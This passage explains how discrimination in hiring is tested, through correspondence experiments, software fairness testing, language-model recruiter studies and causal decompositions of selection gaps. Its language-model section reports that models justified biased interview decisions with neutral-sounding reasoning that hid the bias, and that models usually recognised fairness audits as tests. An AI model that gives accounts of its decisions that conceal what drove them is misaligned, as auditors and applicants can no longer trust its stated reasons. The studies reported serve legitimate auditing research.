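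The amendment permits companies to test for bias but, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) emphasizes, does not require them to. The AI Act does require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but the amending regulation postponed this duty to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. In late 2026, a recruitment company may therefore collect applicants' ethnicity for a bias test if it meets the conditions, but the AI Act does not yet require the test.

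The safeguards could also make a company's results harder to check. Article 4a forbids the company to transfer the sensitive data to other parties or give them access to it, which may prevent an outside auditor from working with the original records. Deleting the data protects the people in it but also prevents anyone from later searching the dataset for a mistake like the one Barenstein found in ProPublica's.

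## Experiments that change the sensitive attribute

A tester can invent applicants, change what a decision-maker sees about their race or sex, keep the rest of each application the same, and observe whether the decision changes. This is a more direct test of causal discrimination than observational methods provide. Because the applicants are invented, the tester doesn't need to know any real person's race or sex, so gaps in company data don't prevent the test. Social scientists have tested employers this way for decades, and the same method works on software.

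### Correspondence experiments

In a *correspondence experiment*, researchers answer real job advertisements with fictitious applications that signal different races or sexes, usually through the applicant's name, and count how often employers respond. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), ran the best-known one in Boston and Chicago. It had four steps:

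1. They took résumés from job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and replaced schools and employers in one city with equivalents from the other. They sorted the results into a higher-quality and a lower-quality pool.
2. They chose first names that were much more common among either Black or white babies in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which the records marked as distinctively Black but many people did not recognize as such.
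3. For each advertisement, they usually picked two higher-quality and two lower-quality résumés. A random draw decided which résumé of each quality got a Black-sounding name and which got a white-sounding one.
4. They faxed or mailed the résumés with the number of a voicemail box, and counted the calls and emails that invited an applicant to an interview.

Researchers answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with 4,870 résumés, half under white-sounding names and half under Black-sounding names. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The gap of 3.2 percentage points is about four times its standard error. The researchers estimated that a white-sounding name raised the callback rate by as much as eight more years of experience would.

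A toolkit could have calculated the same gap, an impact ratio of 0.67. The ratio was also 0.67 for the blue and green applicants, whose table was consistent with both a fair and an unfair employer. Here it supports a causal conclusion because the names were assigned at random and so had no systematic connection with the applicants' qualifications. The résumés with white-sounding names listed 7.86 years of experience on average and the others 7.83, and 72% of each group had a college degree. Apart from sampling error, P(callback | name) therefore equals P(callback | do(name)), and no unrecorded qualification can explain the difference.

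The experiment is much less informative about any single employer. For 83% of the advertisements, no résumé got a callback. Employers favored the white-sounding names for 8.4% of the advertisements and the Black-sounding names for 3.5%. With at most four résumés per advertisement, chance alone would produce some differences in each direction.

Kline, Rose and Walters designed the experiment in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022) to test individual companies. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, choosing up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Most jobs received eight applications, sent in pairs a day or two apart, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair. Within 30 days, the companies contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a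 gap of about 2.1 percentage points.

The impact ratio is 0.92, so the companies as a group would pass the four-fifths rule even though the names affected their decisions. The average also hides large differences between companies. The 20% of companies that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but only because some companies favored men and others favored women. An audit that pooled all 108 companies would have found that they satisfied independence for sex.

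With at most about 1,000 applications per company, a gap of two percentage points at one company could easily be chance. Kline and colleagues therefore used a statistical method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5%. It identified 23 companies as discriminating against applicants with Black names, about one of which may have been included by mistake. The gaps varied little with which outside firm's software ran a company's hiring website. The researchers take this as a sign that screening algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between companies.

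Both experiments stop at the first contact, so they can't show who would have got the job or at what salary. Some employers may not have noticed the names, so the gap may understate how strongly the others reacted. Even so, these results are much closer to evidence of disparate treatment than an impact ratio is. Kline and colleagues say an employer nominally violates the Civil Rights Act if perceived race affects whom it contacts, although they are unsure whether such statistics alone would win a case.

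### Switching a field in software

Themis, the program that generates its own test cases, applies this idea to software. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, call a program causally fair with respect to a characteristic if changing that characteristic never changes the program's output. To test for this, the user supplies the program and a list of the values that each field can take. Themis fills in all the fields at random, runs the program, changes only the sensitive field and runs the program again. If the field has more than two values, Themis tries them in turn until the decision changes or no values remain. The *causal discrimination score* is

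score = inputs whose decision changes / inputs generated.

The What-If Tool lets a user change the sensitive attribute by hand, one record at a time. Themis repeats the change on invented people until its estimate of how often the decision changes is precise enough. If the decision changes for 10% of inputs, about 140 inputs give a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence. Auditors don't need to know the correct decision for these invented people, because the test only compares two outputs.

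Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 models trained on US census data or German credit data. Twelve used existing methods designed to prevent discrimination by race or sex. One of these, a decision tree meant to be fair between men and women, selected them at rates only 0.52 percentage points apart on the generated inputs, but its causal discrimination score for sex was 11.27%. Changing a woman to a man must therefore have helped in about 5.9% of cases and hurt in about 5.4%, or the reverse, so the effects nearly cancelled in the selection rates.

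That tree was the worst case. Six of the 12 models scored below 0.3% on the attribute they were designed for. However, a model designed for one attribute could do badly on another. The same tree changed its decision for 38% of inputs when race changed, and a model designed to be fair by race did so for 34.5% of inputs when sex changed.

A high score for several attributes together is less striking than the same score for one, because Galhotra and colleagues prove that adding an attribute never lowers the score. One ordinary model scored 98.1% for country of birth and race together, which means that for 98.1% of inputs, at least one other combination of country and race led to a different decision. The census data list dozens of countries, so there were many combinations that could change the decision.

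A score of zero can mislead too. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to be maintenance technicians, and a model accepts everyone who used to work at a local factory that employed mostly men:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Worked at the factory, accepted | 400 | 100 |
| Did not work there, rejected | 100 | 400 |
| Selection rate | 80% | 20% |
| Decisions that change when the tester switches sex | 0 | 0 |

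The model ignores the sex field, so its causal discrimination score is 0, although the impact ratio is only 0.25. Comparing selection rates on Themis's random inputs would show no gap either, because Themis would generate women who had worked at the factory as often as men who had. The gap appears only when the company uses its real applicants, which Themis also allows. Galhotra and colleagues call this kind of result "apparent discrimination".

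The score of 0 correctly describes how the model uses the sex field. As with the technicians' certificate, whether the rule is acceptable depends on whether the job requires factory experience. But even if someone chose the rule because few women had worked at the factory, switching the sex field would not reveal that motive.

### Language models as recruiters

Employers have also begun to use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to read job applications. Researchers can run many correspondence experiments on these models without deceiving employers, but the results conflict, even on which group has the advantage.

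Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or white. Fourteen models each judged 24,024 pairs, deciding whether to invite each candidate to a telephone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names, and nine significantly favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Most of the later models also favored women, and none significantly favored men.

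Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that developers' later training methods caused it. This is plausible, but a single model from 2023 is weak evidence for a trend. The names also affected answers more often than the gaps suggest. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 15% of pairs, although its overall gap was only three points. Some of those differences may not be due to race, since a model might also respond differently to two white names.

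Karvonen and Marks (2025) found much larger gaps when they made the task more realistic in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. With a short prompt that warned against discrimination, the models showed little bias. The researchers then added details such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favoring Black over white candidates and women over men. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they gave neutral-sounding justifications that did not reveal the bias.

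In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They had five models estimate salaries, and all five gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by about 1% to 3%. However, the versions differed in more than names and pronouns. One female version described an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the male version of the same résumé described a "technical" professional and "technical lead".

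The researchers then gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions. The male name, form of address and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. Where this effect was statistically detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions for the rest. The headline result of Keita and colleagues therefore partly measures how the models respond to stereotyped wording. Such wording can affect real applicants too, but a response to it isn't the same as a response to sex.

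The results also differ partly because the studies used different questions. A model could be more willing to interview a woman and still suggest a lower salary for her, so Gao's and Keita's results could both be correct.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested the effect of the question's format. They showed five newer models the same applications under different names and asked the models to rate, accept or reject, or rank the candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons, which covered hiring, lending and medical triage, remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In yes/no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded gaps above 0.5. This is good evidence that these five models treat names almost equally when the prompt is short, but it does not rule out the larger gaps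 that Karvonen and Marks produced by adding company details.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models usually recognized the test. Experiments on employers seldom have this problem, because an employer who receives four ordinary résumés has little reason to suspect a test. When four candidates had identical applications under different names, the models always ranked them equal, and when asked about the purpose of the request, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a preference. But the most obvious design, one application under several names, can't show how a model ranks candidates who differ in other ways, so Vohra and Ravikiran had to mix the names with applications of different quality.

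### Names, class and unrealistic people

*An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names* (2017) states that these experiments assume people respond to the race a name suggests and not to some other factor. The most obvious other factor is social class. *AgentFairBench* (2026), the source of the applications that Vohra and Ravikiran used, calls its lists of names "a deliberately coarse proxy for perceived demographics", partly because names that signal race also signal class.

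Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records that gave the mother's education to test whether employers were responding to class. If they were, they should have preferred names common among the children of better-educated mothers. Among girls named Aisha, 77% had a mother who had finished high school, compared with 31% of girls named Latonya. Yet employers called back 2.2% of applicants named Aisha and 9.1% of those named Latonya. Callbacks tended to fall as mothers' education rose in all four groups of names, Black and white, male and female.

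None of these correlations was statistically significant, which is evidence against a strong class effect. But each group had at most nine names, so the test can't rule out a weak one. Kline and colleagues used more names and also found no statistically detectable differences between first names of the same race and sex. Class may still explain some of the gap, but *Testing discrimination in practice* points out that this would not make the employers' behavior morally acceptable.

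In software, changing one characteristic without its correlates can produce unrepresentative inputs, as Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge. The census data they used record family relationships as well as sex, so switching only the sex of a married man can produce a female "husband". The training data will contain few such cases, if any, so the model's response to one may be a poor guide to how it treats real women. Galhotra and colleagues note that FairML changes correlated inputs together, which finds more realistic cases but can mask others. Deciding what else should change along with a person's sex requires causal assumptions, as counterfactual fairness does.

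Keeping the correlates fixed also leaves some discrimination out of the measurement. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned addresses at random, so the callback gap they measured does not include any disadvantage that Black applicants suffer because of where they live. *Testing discrimination in practice* therefore treats such experiments as tests of *blindness*, meaning whether a decision-maker uses the sensitive attribute directly, and says they are likely to underestimate how much morally irrelevant characteristics affect callbacks.

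A tester can change a detail that correlates with the sensitive attribute instead of changing the name. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory), and the models' decisions became racially biased. A college can also signal prestige, so this alone did not show that the models were responding to race. Karvonen and Marks then used a separate dataset to find the patterns of activity inside each model that distinguished Black from white people, and set these to a neutral midpoint. This greatly reduced the bias, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college and used it.

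### Can race change in isolation?

A more fundamental objection is to the idea of changing only a person's race. Phenomenal World (2019) traces one influential version of this idea to *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corp.*, a US employment case that Judea Pearl cites in support of a causal theory of discrimination. The court asked whether the employer would have done the same to an employee of a different race if "everything else had been the same".

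Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this model of discrimination "is wrong". The title refers to a television sketch in which Eddie Murphy explores New York disguised as a white man. The sketch treats race as something a person can put on or take off while otherwise staying the same. Kohler-Hausmann argues that race cannot be separated from a person's other traits in this way, because social meanings and practices make up racial categories. Accent, neighborhood or schooling may be part of what it means to be Black in the United States, in which case nobody could change a person's race while keeping everything else the same.

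Ayres and Siegelman sent 38 people to bargain for cars at about 150 dealerships, in pairs that differed in race or sex. The testers had similar ages and education, wore similar clothes, drove similar rented cars and followed a script. Dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than their offers to white men. The researchers did not try to remove differences in accent. Whether they should have depends on what one takes race to be, and one can't determine that from the prices. If accent is a separate trait, the pairs were badly matched, but if it is part of race, the researchers were right to leave it alone.

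Kohler-Hausmann also calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", meaning that the word both describes an act and judges it, as "cruel" does. Finding that race made a difference is therefore not enough to identify discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann holds that identifying it also requires an account of the social practices that make up the racial categories, and a moral theory of what is fair in the setting.

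One reply is that these experiments do not have to change anyone's race. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* focuses on the signal through which race affects a decision. Whatever race is, a researcher can replace "Emily" with "Lakisha" on a résumé and measure how employers respond. Other researchers define the cause as the employer's perception of the applicant's race. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), this is the predominant view in causal inference, and its supporters commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment. If they are right, such a study could establish or discredit a claim of discrimination in court, but that is a large inference because names may also signal class.

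The reply holds for the narrow claim that the names caused the gap of 3.2 percentage points, which is true under any theory of race. To conclude that the employers wrongly discriminated by race, one still has to argue that the names signaled race and that employers should not have responded to them. This is easy for Lakisha and Emily, because hardly anyone thinks such a name is a good reason to ignore an application. *Testing discrimination in practice* credits Kohler-Hausmann with a similar point, that these experiments are valuable because they trigger a strong and valid moral intuition. The argument would be harder if the signal were a college or a language, which might matter for the job.

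Researchers can also avoid the problem by changing the procedure instead of the person. A journal editor can randomly assign papers to be reviewed with or without the authors' names, then compare women's acceptance rates under the two procedures. The authors are real people, and nobody has to decide which of their characteristics belong to their sex. The result shows the effect of hiding names. Whether reviewers discriminate is a different question, but the effect of hiding names may be more useful to an editor choosing a procedure.

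### The access each test requires

| Method | What the tester needs | What the tester can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Observational check | Records of decisions and of people's race or sex, and usually of outcomes too | Any way to run the system |
| Correspondence experiment | A way to apply, and many believable applications | The employer's consent, records or software |
| Switching a field in software | The ability to run the program on chosen inputs | Recorded outcomes, real applicants' data and the program's code |

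Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors of AI systems should at least be able to submit their own inputs and see the outputs. This lets auditors attribute what they find to the system itself and test the system before anyone uses it on real people. Such access can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. It also covers only the program, so the auditor wouldn't see how a recruiter could add or remove bias by overriding its recommendations.

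Outsiders seldom have this access to a vendor's scoring model, but they can send a résumé to almost any employer that advertises a job. Even that is getting harder, and Kline and colleagues had to drop some companies partway through their experiment because of new technical barriers on the hiring websites. Testers also can't repeat decisions that managers made last year, or that a model made before the company replaced it, so investigators usually have only the records of those decisions.

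## Estimates that add a causal model to observational data

Investigators who have only past records can still estimate causal effects if they state their assumptions about how the records came about, but the estimates are only as good as those assumptions. Several methods take this approach, and they differ mainly in which effects they count as discrimination.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to be maintenance technicians. As in the first hiring example, the company accepts 50% of the men and 32% of the women, but it now also records each applicant's field of study and experience.

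| Field and experience | Women who applied | Women accepted | Men who applied | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering, long | 60 | 33 (55%) | 420 | 252 (60%) |
| Engineering, short | 140 | 63 (45%) | 280 | 140 (50%) |
| Other field, long | 240 | 84 (35%) | 180 | 72 (40%) |
| Other field, short | 560 | 140 (25%) | 120 | 36 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 320 (32%) | 1,000 | 500 (50%) |

The causal graph has an arrow from sex to field of study, because schools steered girls away from engineering. It also has arrows from sex, field and experience to the decision. Experience depends on age, and the men who apply tend to be older than the women. Since sex does not determine age, a double-headed arrow joins sex and experience to show an association that neither variable causes.

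### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if its probability would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. In symbols, for every group a, every other group a′ and all features x,

P(R(a) = r | X = x, A = a) = P(R(a′) = r | X = x, A = a).

R(a′) is the decision the person would receive if A were a′ and everything that A influences had changed accordingly. Consider a woman with short experience who did not study engineering, and whose chance of acceptance is 25%. The calculation has three steps:

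1. *Infer her unrecorded characteristics.* Suppose people differ in their inclination towards engineering. Men study it if they are in the top 70% for inclination, but women only if they are in the top 20%. This woman must be in the bottom 80%.
2. *Change her sex.* Her inclination and experience stay the same.
3. *Recalculate the decision.* Of the bottom 80%, the upper 50 percentage points would study engineering as men, which gives her a 62.5% chance of having done so. Her chance of acceptance would be 0.625 × 50% + 0.375 × 30% = 42.5%.

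The company is therefore not counterfactually fair to her. The 17.5-point difference combines the company's own preference for men with the effect of sex on her education.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a model is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the sensitive attribute does not influence. In the hiring graph, experience meets this condition but field of study does not. Deleting the sensitive attribute from the inputs can make a model less fair. In one of their examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while people of a certain race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than others. An insurer that charges more for red cars would overcharge people of that race. With a linear model, the insurer could correct this by adding race to the inputs.

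Researchers disagree about how much this criterion differs from equal selection rates. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) responds to a paper that called the two basically the same. They differ in the hiring graph, where a company that accepted everyone with long experience and nobody else would be counterfactually fair but would accept 60% of men and 30% of women. But if sex had no association with experience, counterfactual fairness would imply equal selection rates.

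### Unacceptable paths and proxies

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of the attribute. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, count only effects along paths that people judge unacceptable. If only the direct path is unacceptable, the measure is

E[R(man, field chosen as a woman)] − E[R(woman)].

One such estimate compares women's actual acceptance rate with the rate they would have had if the company had treated them as men but their fields of study had stayed the same. The difference is called a *path-specific effect*.

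Nabi and Shpitser show that raw rates can be very misleading when another factor influences the attribute being tested. In their invented data, an employer hires 6.0% of applicants with a criminal conviction and 5.2% of those without one, so convictions seem to do no harm. But 99% of the men and 1% of the women have convictions, and the employer prefers men. It hires 6% of men with convictions and 20% of men without them. For women, the rates are 1% and 5%. If convictions were unrelated to sex, the employer would hire 3.5% of people with convictions and 12.5% of those without them.

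Kilbertus and colleagues offer an alternative that avoids interventions on sex or race. The analyst labels some variable P, such as a name, as a proxy that should not affect decisions. A model is free of *proxy discrimination* if

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

for all values p and p′. They call this the benevolent viewpoint, because it allows every path from the attribute to the decision except those through a proxy. They contrast it with the skeptical viewpoint behind unresolved discrimination.

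If field of study is the proxy, the company fails the test, because an engineering background raises the chance of acceptance by 20 points. It could pass by ignoring the field, unless the field also influences another input. If an interviewer's rating is αA + βP + noise, where A is sex and P is the proxy, the company would also have to subtract βP from the rating. This is the general form of the correction for male first names described earlier. The corrected rating still contains αA, so a model without proxy discrimination can depend on sex in other ways.

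The three criteria can disagree about the same company:

| | Current decisions | Men accepted at the rates for comparable women | Everyone with long experience accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates for men and women | 50% and 32% | 45% and 32% | 60% and 30% |
| Impact ratio | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| No direct effect of sex | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| No proxy discrimination by field | Fails | Fails | Holds |
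| Counterfactual fairness | Fails | Fails | Holds |

The policy that satisfies all three has the worst impact ratio. It is also counterfactually fair only if sex does not influence experience. If some women have less experience because earlier employers turned them away, the policy is not counterfactually fair.

### Splitting the gap into three parts

An auditor may want to know how much of the 18-point gap each process explains. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim divide such a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts. They sort the recorded variables into four groups: the sensitive attribute, the mediators it influences, the confounders associated with it but not influenced by it, and the outcome. The auditor doesn't need to know how the variables within a group affect one another.

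In the hiring example, field is the mediator and experience is the confounder. The calculation uses one formula,

Σ P(accepted | s₁, field, experience) × P(field | s₂, experience) × P(experience | s₃),

where the sum runs over the four combinations of field and experience. The analyst starts with s₁, s₂ and s₃ all set to "woman" and changes them to "man" one at a time.

| Acceptance rates (s₁) | Fields (s₂) | Experience (s₃) | Selection rate | Change |
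|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's | Women's | Women's | 32% | |
| Men's | Women's | Women's | 37% | 5 points, direct |
| Men's | Men's | Women's | 47% | 10 points, indirect |
| Men's | Men's | Men's | 50% | 3 points, spurious |

For the second row, the analyst applies men's acceptance rates to the women who applied: 60 × 60% + 140 × 50% + 240 × 40% + 560 × 30% = 370 of 1,000. For the third row, the analyst also supposes that 70% of the women studied engineering, as the men did, while the share with long experience stays at 30%. The four groups then contain 210, 490, 90 and 210 women, and at men's acceptance rates the company would accept 470.

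This is the same kind of reweighting as in the Berkeley admissions data. The results have a causal meaning only under further assumptions:

- *Direct part.* Men and women with the same field and experience must not differ in any unrecorded way that affects the decision. There must also be some men and some women in each of the four groups.
- *Indirect part.* If the women had been men, they would have chosen their fields as men with the same experience did. Nothing unrecorded may influence both field and decision.
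- *Spurious part.* Sex must not influence experience.

All three parts are also calculated only from people who applied, so if the company's advertisements discouraged women from applying, the 18 points do not include that effect.

The order of the steps makes no difference here because the preference for men is 5 points in every row. If that preference were larger among engineers, changing the fields first would give different direct and indirect parts than changing them last. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore average the results from both orders.

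An average effect can also hide discrimination. In one example, a start-up puts young women at a 20-point disadvantage and older men at a 20-point disadvantage. The average direct effect is zero, so an auditor would have to estimate the effect separately for each age group to detect the discrimination.

In 2018 census data on US government employees, Plečko and Bareinboim find that men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. They estimate a direct effect of $9,980 and take it as evidence of disparate treatment. "Direct" means only that the effect does not pass through a recorded mediator, so if sex affects pay through something the census did not record, such as salary negotiation, the $9,980 includes that effect too. Under the paper's own formula, the published parts of the pay gap add up to about $16,800 instead of $14,000, so at least one figure or sign appears to be wrong.

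### Changing which paths count as discrimination

The decomposition does not determine how much of a gap is discriminatory. To determine that, someone must decide which differences the company may take into account. US disparate-impact law treats this as a question of business necessity.

| Differences that the job justifies | Discriminatory part of the gap |
|---|---|
| Field and experience | 5 points |
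| Field only | 8 points |
| Experience only | 15 points |
| Neither | 18 points |

If a court decides that technicians do not need an engineering background, the discriminatory part rises from 5 points to 15, although the records and the graph stay the same. Nabi and Shpitser note that a fitness test may be appropriate for construction workers but not for accountants. In *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), what counts as discriminatory likewise depends on the setting and on what the variables mean.

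A court might also accept only some of the variables in a group. In the COMPAS data, Plečko and Bareinboim attribute about 5.3 points of the racial gap in predicted risk to criminal history and the current charge, and another 4.3 points to the association of race with age and sex. They then imagine a judge who accepts the use of age, prior offenses and the charge, but not of sex or juvenile offenses. Each figure combines permitted and forbidden variables, so neither would be enough to apply this ruling.

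Separating the paths further is not always possible. Suppose engineers gain experience faster than other people, so that field influences experience. A court might accept the direct effect of field on hiring but not its effect through experience. To isolate the direct effect, an analyst would have to assign each woman the field she would have chosen as a man, but the experience she would gain in the field she actually chose. Researchers call field a *recanting witness* here because it has to take two values at once. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) explains that the data do not determine such an effect. Nabi and Shpitser would rather wait for a better method than apply an improper correction that leaves discrimination in place.

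### Adding a hidden common cause

The assumptions about unrecorded variables are harder to defend. Suppose that interviewers notice practical aptitude but do not record it. Half of the men and half of the women have it, and people with aptitude are more likely to study engineering. Since fewer women study engineering, those who do are an unusually able group:

| People with aptitude | Women | Men |
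|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 90% | 65% |
| Other field | 40% | 15% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

Now suppose that aptitude raises the chance of acceptance by 40 percentage points and field of study has no effect. Among both men and women, aptitude is 50 percentage points more common in engineers than in other applicants, so the company accepts engineers at a rate 20 percentage points higher, which matches the difference in the records.

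Within each field, aptitude is 25 percentage points more common among women than among men. This difference should give women a 10-point advantage in acceptance, but the company accepts them 5 points less often than men. Its direct preference for men must therefore be 15 points.

The same records thus fit either a direct effect of 5 points and an indirect effect of 10, or a direct effect of 15 and no indirect effect. The spurious part is 3 points in both cases. An auditor who ignored aptitude would attribute most of the gap to schools even if the company caused it.

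### Sensitivity analysis and bounds

A *sensitivity analysis* calculates how strong a hidden variable would have to be to change a conclusion. If the variable has the same effect on men and women and the same imbalance in every row, the formula for the hiring example is

direct effect = 5 + h × d.

Here h is the number of percentage points the hidden characteristic adds to the chance of acceptance. Among people with the same field and experience, the imbalance d is the share of women who have the characteristic minus the share of men who have it. For aptitude, this gives 5 + 40 × 0.25 = 15.

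The company could attribute the direct effect to an unrecorded license that raises the chance of acceptance by 20 points. This would work only if the license were 25 points more common among men than among women with the same field and experience, which the auditor could check with a small survey. Let h be the license's effect in points, and d the share of men who hold it minus the share of comparable women. If the auditor knows only that h is between 0 and 20 and d is between −0.25 and 0.25, the direct effect is between 0 and 10 points. This wide range still rules out a direct preference for women.

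Bounds are also useful for counterfactual fairness. The earlier figure of 42.5% depends on the assumption that every woman who studied engineering would also have done so as a man. Without this assumption, the chance that the woman in the example would have studied engineering as a man is between 62.5% and 87.5%. Her chance of acceptance as a man is therefore between 42.5% and 47.5%. More data would not narrow the range, but even its lower end is well above her actual chance of 25%.

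Plečko and Bareinboim prove that data and a causal graph are not, in general, enough to determine whether a decision is counterfactually fair when there are mediators. Kusner and colleagues require a complete model, including equations for how each variable responds to the others. Plečko and Bareinboim object that few outsiders could justify such a model. They also object that opposite effects can cancel. If women perform better than men and a manager's preference for men exactly offsets this in their pay, the pay is counterfactually fair even though the manager discriminates directly.

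### Causal fairness as a rule for decisions

Other critics study the effects of designing decisions to satisfy a causal criterion. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, simulate a college with 100,000 applicants. Race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which affect their preparation and test scores. The college knows only each applicant's race and test score. To be counterfactually fair, it must admit everyone with the same probability, as in a lottery.

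The proof also applies to the hiring graph. Among applicants with short experience, some combination of sex and field has the highest chance of acceptance. Counterfactual fairness requires that chance to equal the average chance the same people would have had as the opposite sex. An average can equal the highest value only if everyone in it has that value. So as long as people of the opposite sex could have ended up in either field, everyone with short experience must have the same chance. The company can therefore base its decisions only on experience. In the college example, adding age would allow admission by age but not by test score.

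Suppose that 80% of engineers and 40% of other applicants would do the job well, regardless of experience. If the company accepts everyone with long experience, it hires 900 people, including 300 women, and 552 of the 900 do the job well. If it instead hired 200 female engineers, 150 other women and 550 male engineers, 660 of the 900 would do the job well and 350 would be women. Anyone who values good performance, more women in the job, or both would prefer the second policy.

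Nilforoshan and colleagues call a policy *strongly Pareto dominated* if everyone in a defined set of people prefers some other feasible policy. In their college example, these people all value graduation but give different weights to diversity. The main theorem is that, under mild conditions, policies satisfying several causal criteria are dominated for almost every distribution of the data. The theorem does not establish that every group is worse off, although Nilforoshan and colleagues warn that such policies may harm the groups they are meant to protect.

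The theorem has limits that favor defenders of causal methods. The lottery result assumes that a person's test score could have been almost anything if their race had been different. If race shifted every score by the same amount, the college could use test scores with a different cut-off for each group. Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, so a college would not escape the problem by returning to observational criteria. They prefer to choose the policy with the best expected consequences, which also requires causal estimates.

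A defender of counterfactual fairness could also reject the standard of comparison. Someone who thinks it wrong to hold the effects of discrimination against applicants may accept that fewer students will graduate. This position is coherent, but few colleges would go as far as admitting students by lottery. The criticism has much less force against an auditor who only measures a direct effect. An estimate that the company favors men by 5 points does not commit anyone to counterfactual fairness as a hiring rule.

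### Moral judgments in the graph

Critics also argue that a causal model presents moral choices as technical ones. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that counterfactual fairness has no meaning until someone chooses which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. In the hiring example, an analyst has to decide whether a woman, had she been a man, would have had the same encouragement from her parents, gone to the same school and taken the same career breaks. Kohler-Hausmann's objection that nobody can change race in isolation applies more strongly here than to an experiment that changes only a name.

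*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends causal models because they make the assumptions behind intuitive ideas of fairness explicit. It adds that a notion of fairness that conflicts with the actual causes can produce misleading and undesirable results. This is a good reply for the arrows, because they give a worker's lawyer something more specific to challenge than an impact ratio would. A lawyer who sees the double-headed arrow between sex and experience can object that the women took career breaks to raise children. If the objection succeeds, the 3 points count as indirect instead of spurious, and the company has to justify them or accept responsibility for them.

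The reply is weaker for choices that the graph does not show, such as the analyst's decisions to record courses only as "engineering" or "other" and to include only people who applied. A reader who accepts every arrow may never notice these decisions.

### Software and company audits

Plečko and Bareinboim provide an R package, *faircause*, for their method. The user sorts the columns into the four groups and states which of them are justified by business necessity. The procedure estimates the three parts with 95% confidence intervals. It reports evidence of disparate treatment if the interval for the direct part excludes zero, and evidence of disparate impact if the interval for an indirect or spurious part that the user has not justified excludes zero.

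These labels are too strong for a legal finding, because the procedure does not test for intent or isolate the effect of a particular practice. The intervals also account only for sampling error, so in the aptitude example, a company with millions of applicants would get a very narrow interval around the wrong direct effect.

None of the audits of pymetrics, HireVue, LinkedIn and Facebook described above reports a decomposition of this kind. LinkedIn's team came closest when it looked for the source of a gender gap in its model's errors, but it did not estimate separate causal paths. To make such an estimate, a company would need records of sex, decisions and the mediators. It would also have to state which mediators it considers necessary for the job, and a worker could dispute this in court.
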